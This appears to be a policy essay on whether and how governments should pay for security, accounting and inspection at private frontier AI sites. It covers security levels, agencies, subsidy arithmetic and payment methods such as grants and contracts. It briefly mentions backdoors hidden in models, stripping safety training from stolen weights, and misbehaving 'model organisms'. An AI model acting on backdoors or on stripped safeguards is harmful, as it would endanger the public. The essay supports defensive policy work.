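# Public funding of security and inspection at privately owned AI facilities

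## What a frontier AI site contains and who pays to protect it now

Public funding of security and inspection at privately owned AI facilities means using government money, staff or equipment to protect, track or examine what companies hold at their own AI sites. A frontier AI site is a data centre or office where a company trains, stores or runs the most capable current AI models. Companies own most of these sites, but a thief who copies a model or a saboteur who corrupts one could hurt people who have never dealt with the company. Governments have paid to protect sites they don't own for similar reasons, as when the United States funded security at nuclear sites in Russia and other countries through its Material Protection, Control and Accounting (MPC&A) programme. They have hardly started doing this for AI, and anyone designing a programme first has to know what is on the site, who controls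 each part of it and what governments already pay for.

### The parts of a site

Most of a site is hardware. Companies run frontier systems on clusters of hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the think tank IAPS, and the chips need power and cooling on an industrial scale. The cooling, power and fire-suppression systems have their own control computers, which an intruder can attack without touching a model. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) notes that many of these parts come from a small set of vendors with opaque supply chains. Sites are also exposed to physical attack. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI.

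A thief would most want the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because whoever copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief with the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group on AI security, said in a talk (Thiergart 2025, in *Security*) that the new owner can also strip out whatever safety training the developer put in.

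A site holds models that the public never sees. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, lists several kinds that companies keep for internal use. They include versions without safeguards, which staff use for safety tests, and "model organisms", which researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour. Some of these would do more harm in the wrong hands than the product on sale.

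A frontier AI site also holds research code and the know-how behind it. Model weights run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them and moving them takes time, but a training method may fit in a few lines of code or a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats such knowledge as a separate asset, spread across documents, chat messages, experimental systems and people's heads. The paper concludes that cyber controls alone cannot contain this knowledge, and that the main defence is to limit how much of it any one person or system has.

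The staff are also part of the site. Thiergart recalled a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design, and argued that US security clearances take too long for an industry with so many foreign technical staff. The American Security Project notes that no federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centres. Models may also count as insiders, since companies now give some of them access to the systems that train and deploy other models.

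IAPS distinguishes a site's main network, which carries the data, from its management network, which technicians use to control the machines. Weights can leave through either. Thiergart said that in 2025 some researchers still had weights on their own hardware and laptops, so a programme that secured only the data centre would have missed those copies. She expected companies to scale back the practice.

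### Three firms, three signatures

An AI developer may own neither the chips nor the building it uses. For example, it may train its model on servers rented from a cloud company, which leases the hall from a landlord. In that case, the landlord controls the fence, the loading dock and the power supply. The cloud company controls the servers and both networks, and the developer controls the weights, the research code and its researchers' accounts. The operator is whichever of the three runs the site, whether or not it owns the building or the chips.

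A funder may need the developer, the cloud company and the landlord all to sign the terms on money and access. A grant for cameras at the loading dock is useless unless the landlord cooperates, and a cap on outgoing data needs the cloud company's engineers. If only the developer has signed, its promise to admit inspectors does not bind the landlord. An official who negotiates with the developer alone may find this out late. IAPS puts weaknesses for which several vendors share responsibility among the most urgent to fix. This makes sense because each firm can reasonably assume that the gap is another's responsibility.

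### Security, accounting and inspection

A government could pay for three different kinds of work at such a site.

Security means any measure that makes theft or sabotage harder. One such measure is to cap how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. In an invented example, a two-terabyte file would take about 27 minutes to leave through a connection of 10 gigabits per second, and about eighteen and a half days through one capped at 10 megabits per second. The cap would not by itself stop the theft, but it would give defenders more than two weeks to notice it.

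Accounting means keeping and checking records of the items a site holds and where they go. A typical task is to list every copy of a model's weights and check the list each week against what the storage systems contain. A company cannot guard a copy it does not know it has, and RAND lists forgotten, less secure copies of sensitive data among the known routes for theft.

In an inspection, someone from outside checks what a company has reported about itself. An inspector might pick twenty servers from the company's list, walk to each one, and confirm that it is in its listed location and runs the declared software.

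Protecting a model from theft doesn't show whether it is safe to use. A closely guarded model may still help a customer break into a bank. Checking what a model can do is a separate job, and a government can fund one while neglecting the other. Testing can also add to the security work, because government evaluators often ask for versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so they can test for dangerous abilities. If such a version leaves the company's systems, somebody has to guard another copy of an unusually dangerous file.

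### The five security levels

The RAND report's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, are the usual measure of protection against theft. They rank a site by the most capable attacker it can withstand.

| Level | Attacker the site should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets, with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations, in most of their standard operations |
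| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations |

RAND defines a site at SL3 or SL4 as one that can "likely" thwart its attackers, but for SL5, the highest level, it requires only that one could plausibly claim the site can do so.

To build the scale, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and senior security staff at AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from unpatched software and bribery to an armed break-in, and scored each one's feasibility from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. The scale requires a defence against each method starting at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight of the 38 methods are probably infeasible for every class of attacker up to crime syndicates but feasible for states. A site that moves from SL3 to SL4 therefore has to add new defences as well as improve its existing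 ones. The experts agreed much less about what states can do than about what criminals can do, so the upper levels are less certain.

Anyone who wants to write a security level into a funding agreement faces two limits. The levels cover theft of weights but not sabotage or theft of research ideas, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up a second five-step scale for the ideas. Companies also do not publish their level, so the public has only outsiders' estimates.

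Those estimates, which are informed personal judgements and not audit results, put the leading companies in the middle of the scale. In May 2025 Thiergart judged that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well below the rest. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* described the leading companies as roughly equivalent to SL3. According to the essay, Anthropic has one SL4 measure, which allows only approved programs to run, and limits outgoing data using software, where SL4 calls for hardware. The essay also lists Anthropic's lapses in the spring of 2026, the worst of which was a reported breach in which outsiders used a contractor's access to reach the unreleased Mythos Preview model. If the estimates are right, the defences around the most valuable models should stop a criminal gang but not a determined state.

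Current best practice does not reach SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, and getting there would require AI companies, cloud firms, data-centre providers and governments to work together. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

### The public bodies involved

Four agencies come up again and again in this field, and it helps to know which of the jobs above each one does.

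The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models and writes voluntary guidance. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations and had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access to AI models*. Its parent agency, NIST (2026), says the newest agreements allow testing in classified settings. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote about reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings, so it is uncertain how much of this work the public will see.

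The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals intelligence and cyber agency. Under an executive order of June 2026, its director decides which models are good enough at hacking to need closer review before release. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August that the agency wants "access to all the models". Access here can mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government network or testing it, none of which lets an official enter a data centre.

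The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues binding security orders to civilian federal agencies and offers help to the owners of critical infrastructure. The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, each with a lead agency, but data centres are not a sector of their own. The American Security Project concludes that no single agency is responsible for studying the risks to data centres or for leading the response to an attack on one.

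Britain's AI Security Institute tests models much as CAISI does, and Microsoft has signed similar agreements with both. The institute also takes part in research on protecting model weights, which is closer to site security than CAISI's testing work is.

### Who pays in December 2026

No public document found so far describes a dedicated programme in the United States or the United Kingdom that pays for security, accounting or inspection inside private AI sites. Some American arrangements may be classified, and the annual defence acts could fund this work under another name.

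The US government funds several activities related to these sites. It pays CAISI's staff to test models. It also buys AI services, and a cloud provider that hosts federal AI systems must meet the physical security rules of FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services. Agencies' payments presumably cover some of the cost of meeting those rules, but the rules are meant to protect federal systems and data, and any protection they give a company's weights is incidental. Discussions of public AI funding also often mention $150 million for the Energy Department's national laboratories through 2026. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* explains that this money is for building AI models with industry. It does not pay for guards or locks at a company's own site.

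British spending follows a similar pattern. In January 2026 the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) set out a joint research programme on protecting weights, run by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. It asked companies for ideas, such as hardware that proves which software it is running and better monitoring of the links between chips, and it planned technical pilots in a controlled environment. It said this was not a funding competition. The government's larger sums go to other AI work. More than £27 million is available for research on making AI behave as intended, £5.6 million of it from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants under the UK government's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme*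 depend on scores for feasibility, impact, governance and value for money, with no separate score for security.

The clearest authority for American agencies to do more to secure private sites is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In it President Trump gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" that would help to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, help with vetting staff, shared research and better physical and cyber security at data centres. Nearly all of this is in-kind assistance, meaning services or equipment that the state supplies instead of money. The memorandum names no sum, and everything in it depends on Congress making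 funds available. The executive order from the same week relies on existing appropriations, leaving it unclear who will pay for the new tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

It is unknown what the European Union and China pay for inside private AI sites, and the American and British evidence does not settle the question. A designer who needs a comparison should not record their spending as zero.

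Proposals are plentiful by comparison. The American Security Project wants more money and staff for CISA, and estimates that the country needs at least $2 billion in extra cyber and physical defences for data centres by 2030. IAPS proposes publicly funded research, with two new programme managers at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to work on the security of AI hardware and its supply chain. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach the top of the RAND scale. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that the intelligence agencies should devote more resources to protecting AI companies from spies (Defense One, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). Thiergart has suggested that the government could offer cheaper power, or exemptions from building rules, to sites that reach a given security level,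 which might not require any grants.

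## Deciding whether public money should pay, and for what

Most of these proposals assume that the government should help pay. That assumption needs an argument, because many of the companies are very rich and would themselves lose a lot if someone stole their models.

### Why companies may spend too little

Writing for the Institute for Progress, Nevo accepts that AI companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property but argues that they will still spend too little on security. One reason is an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. If a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model and plans to use it only in a war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime, so it has little reason to pay for the search that would find the backdoor. Similarly, a company loses sales to whoever steals and copies its model, but if the thief uses the copy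 to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients bear that loss.

The other reason is competition. Security costs money and slows engineers down, so a company that spends heavily on it while its rivals don't may fall behind them. All the companies might prefer that everyone were better protected, but none would want to go first. Former employees of leading AI companies have described a lax approach to safety and security, driven by a wish not to slow progress, according to Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study of how other industries improved their security.

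Both arguments have precedents. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a chemical facility, and an attack on one could hurt them far more than it hurt the owner. In the electricity industry, one utility's neglect can destabilise the whole grid, and after a series of blackouts the utilities drew up common standards. Mitch and colleagues found that the bodies behind such schemes believed market forces alone would not produce enough security. Those bodies responded mainly with rules and conditions on government contracts, so the precedents support intervention but don't show that it should take the form of grants.

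The evidence on whether AI companies will pay for security themselves is mixed. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures for comparable models. If outsiders' estimates are right, the leading companies have since reached about SL3 without any known public programme, which suggests that companies will pay for the middle levels themselves. Nevo's two arguments apply better to SL4 and SL5, because much of the harm from an attack by a state would be to national security. A 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, estimated that SL5 would need perhaps five years of research, which is a long time for a company to work on something its customers may never notice.

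### The arithmetic of a subsidy

Some invented figures show when a subsidy makes sense. Suppose an upgrade costs $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft by five percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion, the upgrade saves it 5% of that, or $100 million a year on average. That is less than the upgrade costs, so the company turns it down. If the same theft would cost society $10 billion, including the company's own loss, the upgrade is worth $500 million a year to society. The smallest subsidy that works is $100 million a year, which covers the company's shortfall.

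Now suppose the theft would cost the company $5 billion. The upgrade would then save it $250 million a year, so it would pay the full $200 million without a subsidy, and a subsidy would only move money from taxpayers to shareholders.

| Illustrative figures, per year | Theft costs the company $2 billion | Theft costs the company $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the upgrade | $200 million | $200 million |
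| Company's gain from lower risk | $100 million | $250 million |
| Society's gain, including the company's | $500 million | $500 million |
| Does the company upgrade unaided? | No | Yes |
| Smallest subsidy that works | $100 million | None needed |

The two cases differ in additionality, meaning the security that exists only because the government spent money. If the companies would have done the work anyway, a programme has achieved nothing, even if every site it paid for is now better protected.

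In this example the dividing line is a company loss of $4 billion, because 5% of $4 billion is $200 million. The company knows better than any official which side of the line it is on, and it can get a grant by understating its loss. Suppose the government offers $100 million a year to each of ten companies without being able to tell them apart. An upgrade at a company that would lose $2 billion spares outsiders $400 million a year in expected harm, which is 5% of the $8 billion that would fall on them. The programme costs $1 billion a year, so its public benefit exceeds its cost only if at least three of the ten upgrades would not have happened without the grant.

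It is even harder to know how much an upgrade reduces the chance of theft. Suppose a theft would cost the company $2 billion and the upgrade costs $200 million. If the upgrade cuts the chance of theft by less than two percentage points, it isn't worth the money even to society. If it cuts the chance by ten points or more, the company has reason enough to pay for it. The case for a subsidy holds only between those two figures. Mitch and colleagues note that there is little precedent showing how a security lapse at an AI company could cause serious harm to society. An official who writes "five points" in a budget request is therefore making a judgement, and should show how the sums change if it is wrong.

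Competition makes the subsidy more expensive. Suppose the upgrade also delays the company's products, so the company loses $150 million a year to rivals that have not upgraded. It would then give up $350 million to save $100 million, and the smallest subsidy that makes the upgrade worthwhile for the company would rise to $250 million. If all the rivals had to upgrade at the same time, this loss would disappear.

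This is a good reason to prefer a legal duty. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar point about slowing AI development in September 2026, saying that regulation also applies to companies that won't cooperate voluntarily (quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*). But an American law would not impose the same costs on developers in China, so it would solve the problem only among the companies it covers.

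### Objections to paying

The simplest objection to public funding is that the companies can afford to pay for security themselves. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers) reports that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft alone expected to invest as much as $320 billion in AI in 2025, and the upgrade in the example would cost less than a tenth of one per cent of that. But however rich the company in the first case is, upgrading would still leave it $100 million a year worse off. Wealth is therefore a better argument for making companies pay than for leaving them alone. The argument doesn't cover every case, because a smaller developer may not have the money and no company can buy knowledge of a foreign intelligence service's plans. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that companies cannot protect their unreleased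 models alone. Where that is true, it is a reason to offer them help they can't buy.

Subsidies may also favour the companies that are already ahead. Only a handful work at the frontier, so most of the money would go to them. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies with special government support should not be able to turn it into an unfair advantage. It notes that American governments used to restrict how far such companies could expand along their supply chains or combine with rivals. A less drastic option is to pay for things that competitors can also use, such as published designs and testing tools.

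A legal duty has a similar fault, because large companies can meet strict rules more easily than small ones. Egan and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which more than half of European technology stakeholders said that the EU's data protection law and AI Act had made it harder to start and grow companies. Neither law is mainly about protecting AI sites from theft, so the survey is only weak evidence of what a security rule would do.

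Another worry is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will bear the cost. A company that expects a grant next year has a reason to put off an upgrade this year. A partial precedent comes from American telecoms. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recounts that carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and that Congress later had to spend billions of taxpayer dollars on a remedy. The report doesn't suggest that the carriers expected a rescue, so this is weak evidence that companies wait for public money. It is better evidence that a government which warns companies without requiring them to act may end up paying.

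A programme can reduce the temptation to wait by fixing a cut-off date and paying only for work beyond what each company had done or promised by then. But a company that upgraded early at its own expense then gets nothing, while its slower rival gets a grant. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI policies should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious developers. They are writing about the automation of AI research, but the principle applies here too. Paying the early company for its old upgrade would be fairer but would buy no extra security, so it is probably better to offer it money towards its next one.

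### A legal duty instead of a subsidy

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would make developers responsible for securing their AI systems, and its security provisions offer no public money for doing so. The proposed law would exempt small developers by covering only those that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would need a security programme for their model weights, training and operating systems, partners' access and internal development. They would also have to test their defences regularly, give a government agency the details of their programme on request, and report any theft of weights within 15 days.

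Anthropic's proposal would bind Anthropic itself, which gives the company some credibility, though it would also benefit if less careful rivals had to match its spending. The proposal would require protection "scaled to the consequences of compromise" but specifies no security level. Its general list of civil penalties covers failures to run evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents, but not weak security. Separate provisions deal with false statements. A company could plausibly say that it had met the security requirement without buying the $200 million upgrade.

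A regulator with the power to set minimum standards could close that gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the President to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector and wants Congress to let the executive branch set security baselines for it.

Mitch and colleagues compared four ways of raising security at AI companies. They rated legally enforced standards highest for security and compliance, but also as the heaviest burden on industry. Security conditions for selling AI to federal agencies came in the middle, because a developer that dislikes the conditions can choose not to sell to those agencies. Industry-run certification came lower, and voluntary cooperation lowest. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they had too little data on the security of companies under existing schemes to say which kind works best. None of the four options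 gives companies money for their own upgrades, so the comparison doesn't show whether requiring upgrades works better than subsidizing them.

A legal duty also costs the public money. In the example, a law would shift the $100 million shortfall from taxpayers to the company, but the government would still have to pay people to write the rules and check compliance. Mitch and colleagues report that the number of investigators enforcing American health privacy law fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and data breaches rose sharply. CISA can no longer enforce the rules for chemical sites at all, because their legal authority expired in 2023.

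A law also can't make companies install defences that don't exist yet. Current best practice falls short of SL5, so a law that required SL5 immediately would force companies to stop their frontier work or break the law. Public research may have to come first, followed by a duty to use the results once they are ready. Most of Nevo's proposals are for work of this sort, such as research, testing and pilot facilities. Companies could adopt the results voluntarily or because a later law required them to.

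The current US government has neither imposed a security duty on AI companies nor subsidised their security. Its executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary framework and expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting, as National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* explains. The order does not rule out a duty to guard model weights, because such a duty differs from a licence to build a model. Legally enforced standards like those Mitch and colleagues describe would need an act of Congress.

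Some critics would object to both because they trust companies to protect their own property and reputations, and they point to the security commitments that several have published. Mitch and colleagues describe this view and respond that the public has no assurance that companies will keep those commitments when they conflict with commercial interests. Customers might also press companies to improve security, but CNAS (2026), an American think tank, expects customer demand for security to depend on how AI companies choose to make money. That makes it an unreliable substitute for public action.

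Other critics worry about government power. In *Locked Down*, Leicht warns that governments acting in the name of security could concentrate power and leave frontier AI with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". Leicht does not want the government to ignore real threats, but looks for security measures that spread power. Subsidies, like laws, could concentrate it. Zelikow and colleagues note that governments gain more say in how companies handle the risks of their technology when they provide capital, which they present as an opportunity. The risk of concentrating power is a reason for a funding programme to write down what officials may ask for in return for the money and when that right ends.

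Others want the government to take much more responsibility. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, call the security of AI labs a national security responsibility and "not a private business decision". An essay in War on the Rocks (2025) says the government should treat the labs as strategic national assets. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that taxpayers should pay. Nuclear power stations matter to national security too, and American law makes their operators meet federal security requirements.

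### A test for sorting tasks

A designer can sort most tasks by asking three questions in order.

1. Does the task need secrets, legal powers or skills that only a government has? If so, the state has to do it.
2. If not, would the company do it properly at its own expense, by choice or because a law requires it? If so, the company should pay.
3. If not, is the task worth more to society than it costs? If so, the state should pay, but only the part that the company would not. If not, nobody should fund it.

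It often helps to split a task before deciding who should pay for it. For example, commercial testers can look for ordinary weaknesses in a company's network, but Nevo argues that they cannot reproduce the advanced methods of state hackers. The company should pay for the ordinary testing, and the state should run the tests that use those advanced methods.

Routine protection of a site includes updating software, limiting who can open the model weights and keeping a list of every copy. A company needs no special powers to do this, and it protects the company from criminals who could hurt its business directly. The leading companies already seem to do much of it without help. They should pay for it themselves, and a grant would probably add little to what they would do anyway.

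Only the state can share classified threat intelligence. If an intelligence agency learns that a foreign service is trying to recruit one of a company's engineers, the company can't buy that warning elsewhere. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* also names intelligence as something the government can contribute to AI companies' security. But people interviewed by Mitch and colleagues complained that government information is sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that too many agencies are involved. The researchers suggest security clearances for selected company staff, or declassified summaries that leave out the sources. Public money should therefore also pay for the people who turn raw intelligence into information a company's security team can use.

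Research on confidential computing is a good candidate for public funding. It isolates data, including model weights, inside a chip during processing, so that an intruder elsewhere in the system cannot read them. Some AI chips already offer this feature, but according to Mitch and colleagues, nobody had made it work at the scale of frontier training as of 2025. If a company paid to solve the remaining problems, its rivals could copy much of what it learned. Chip makers can still earn money by selling the feature, so the state should leave ordinary product development to them and pay for large-scale trials with published results. IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes such research, along with a small pilot to find out whether advanced security measures are feasible when running models and what they cost.

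Independent inspection needs public money for a different reason. A company can easily afford an inspector, but an inspector who depends on the company for fees may go easy on it. Anthropic suggests government or pooled funding for the outside evaluators who would review its risk assessments, and the same reasoning applies to someone who checks a company's list of servers. A common fund that all developers pay into could also protect the inspector's independence, at less cost to taxpayers, as long as no single developer controlled it.

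Of the five tasks, the $200 million upgrade is the hardest to assign to the company or the state, because who should pay depends on the company's potential losses and the law. The work needs no state powers. The company should pay if a theft would cost it $5 billion or if a law requires the upgrade. If a theft would cost it only $2 billion and no law requires the upgrade, the state has a case for paying $100 million a year, or more if the company would lose sales by upgrading alone. Before agreeing, an official should ask for the company's security plans and budgets from before it heard about the programme, because a grant would buy no extra security if the upgrade was already in them.

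## Choosing how to pay

An official who has decided to cover part of an upgrade still has to choose how to pay. The payment method determines who owns the new equipment and what the government gets in return, and it affects how easily either party can withdraw.

| Method | Who buys | Who owns the equipment | What the state receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free services | The state | The state or its supplier | Information about attacks on the company |
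| Grant with a cost share | The company, which the state partly repays | The company, with limits on selling it or using it for something else | Spending reports and a right to audit them |
| Costs recovered through government contracts | The company | Usually the company | A product from a supplier that must meet security rules |
| Direct contract with CAISI | Whichever party the contract names | Whichever party the contract names | The security work or research it ordered |
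| Equity | The company | The company | Shares, with whatever rights the deal attaches to them |

### Free services

The quickest way to help a company is to give it access to a service the state already runs. The NSA offers free security services to companies that hold Pentagon contracts or handle non-public Pentagon information. One service checks the web addresses that a company's computers try to reach and blocks those known to be hostile. Another scans the company's internet-facing systems for security weaknesses. The NSA pays for the tools, and the company doesn't own them. In return, the agency learns which hostile addresses the company's computers tried to reach and can warn other companies about them.

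This arrangement suits work that only the state can do, such as passing on secret warnings. It is less useful to a site trying to reach SL4 or SL5. A frontier developer probably has a web filter already, so a free one would add little, and external scans do not provide a hardware limit on outgoing data. Some companies may also refuse the offer, because a record of the addresses their staff look up could reveal a good deal about their research and partners, and they would have to trust an intelligence agency to use that record only for defence.

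A free service lasts only as long as the agency can afford to provide it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gives away scanning and advice. According to MeriTalk, the Trump administration's budget proposal for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, would cut CISA's funding by $707 million, when the agency already had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025. If a free service ends, the company has no equipment to continue the work. The state can avoid this by giving away equipment instead, as the United States does when it installs free security upgrades at hospitals that hold radioactive material.

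### Grants with a cost share

Under a grant, the company buys the equipment and the state repays part of the bill. The company's part is the cost share. The Port Security Grant Program, which Congress created after the attacks of September 2001, works this way at American ports, where private companies run many of the terminals. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, helps pay for things such as cameras, patrol boats and cyber defences. A public port authority normally has to pay 25% of a project's cost, and a profit-making company 50%.

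A 50% cost share gives a company a reason to avoid waste, because the company pays half the price of every unnecessary camera. It doesn't prove that the project would not have gone ahead without public money, because a company that would have paid for the whole project will also pay for half of it.

Auditors found that the port grants were slow to improve security. In 2005 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that ports and companies had spent only about a fifth of the money awarded to them, and that some projects had won grants despite poor scores from reviewers. The inspector general also questioned some grants to private companies. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that recipients had drawn only about a quarter of the nearly $1.7 billion awarded for 2006 to 2010, partly because of backlogs in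 federal reviews. FEMA also lacked good measures of whether the grants had made ports safer.

A similar delay would do more damage at an AI site, where the operator might replace the chips before the equipment meant to protect them arrived. An AI grant programme would need a short review period and a way to pay for results. For example, it could withhold the last fifth of each grant until an outside team had tried and failed to copy a large dummy file past the new limit on outgoing data.

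### Costs recovered through government contracts

A cleared defence contractor is a company that the government has approved to handle classified information. It must follow detailed rules on guards, locks, computers and staff, and it buys most of what it needs itself. It can then recover part of the cost through the prices it charges the government, because federal purchasing rules let it count guards' wages, depreciation of security equipment and the expense of meeting military requirements among its costs.

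Contractors normally spread security costs across all their business. If 30% of a company's work is on government contracts that repay its costs, it recovers about 30% of what it spends on security. The company owns any equipment it pays for this way, but the government usually owns equipment that the company charges directly to one such contract.

Recovery through contracts pays for running costs as well as installation, and the payments continue for as long as the work does. It works well for a shipbuilder that sells mostly to the navy, but an AI company that sells mostly to the public would recover very little. Four frontier developers won Pentagon contracts in 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). Suppose a company takes in $10 billion a year, including $200 million from the Pentagon.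 Government work would be 2% of its business, so it would recover only $4 million of a $200 million upgrade. Under a fixed-price contract, officials may not be able to tell how much of the price went to security.

Contracts can also require security without promising to pay for it. The main American law of this kind is U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence act. It requires the Secretary of Defense to write cyber and physical security rules for the AI that the department acquires, and to apply them to the contractors that develop, deploy, store or host it. The rules must cover model weights, source code, training methods and data. The strictest must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the government computers used for intelligence, military and classified work. The Secretary must also weigh the benefits of the rules against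 how much they would slow AI development.

Section 1513 requires a plan that "identifies resource requirements and funding mechanisms", but it has no clause promising to repay contractors. A company would have to recover the cost through its prices, if it could recover it at all. The section applies to AI that the Pentagon acquires, so it might not cover an unreleased research model, even one in the same building as a model the Pentagon uses. It also wouldn't cover a landlord that has no agreement with the Pentagon, unless the developer or the cloud company passed the duty on in its lease.

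These rules may take years. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026), a law firm's guide to the section, notes that Congress set no deadline for them and asked only for a progress report by 16 June 2026. Congress also told the Pentagon to base the rules on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive information. CMMC dates from the defence act for fiscal 2020, but the rule that put it into contracts took effect only on 10 November 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025).

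CMMC's second phase was due on 10 November 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, but the Pentagon suspended it on 13 July. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests this was partly because companies had trouble meeting the existing standards. If ordinary contractors struggled with CMMC, companies will likely need either money or a long lead time to meet rules designed to stop the most capable states.

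A bill that two senators introduced in September 2026, S. 5601, would instead set reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). According to The Vanguard USA, it covers companies that have or want at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts, if they spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. They would have to describe how they vet staff, control access and prevent the theft of model weights, and confirm the information at least every 90 days. They would also have to report anything that posed an acute national security risk within 72 hours. The bill had gone no further than the Senate Armed Services Committee when The Vanguard USA described it in October. The Pentagon would know much more about security at these companies, but the companies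 would still have to pay for any improvement.

### Direct contracts with CAISI

CAISI could also hire AI companies to do security work. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, proposes that Congress let CAISI sign direct contracts with frontier companies to support "priority research and security efforts". Its examples are computing subsidies for research on making models behave as intended, tools to control and verify AI systems, and stronger teams to monitor models. It also proposes that CAISI place staff inside the companies.

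The same kind of contract could pay for a fence or a lock, though those examples include neither. CAISI might pay a developer and its cloud company to install a hardware limit on outgoing data, test it for a year and publish a design that rivals could use. Because CAISI would be buying a specific piece of work, it could write the specification and refuse to pay if the limit failed. A grant officer usually has less control, because the applicant designs the project.

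The contract also has to specify who owns the results. National Law Review warns that companies working for the Pentagon may unintentionally give the government broad rights in their models or data, because those rights can depend on whether public money paid for all or part of the development. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and would use different contract terms, but a developer's lawyers would raise the same concern. The contract should therefore state that paying for a security measure gives the government no rights in the weights that the measure protects.

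A conflict of interest is harder to remove. CAISI tests the companies' models, and if it also paid for their security projects, its staff would have a reason to present those projects as successes. A company negotiating a contract with CAISI might also feel unable to refuse a test. One remedy is to let CAISI choose and pay for the projects while another agency, such as the NSA, judges whether they succeeded.

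Money may be the tighter limit. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to have at least $84 million a year, a figure from an earlier proposal for a staff of 184. That is about $457,000 per employee, which has to cover salaries, computing and everything else the centre buys. A single $100 million upgrade would exceed that budget.

### Shares in the company

A government can also buy part of a company. In August 2025 the US government agreed to put $8.9 billion into the chip maker Intel in return for about 10% of its shares. Of this, $5.7 billion came from grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion came from an existing programme to make secure chips for the military.

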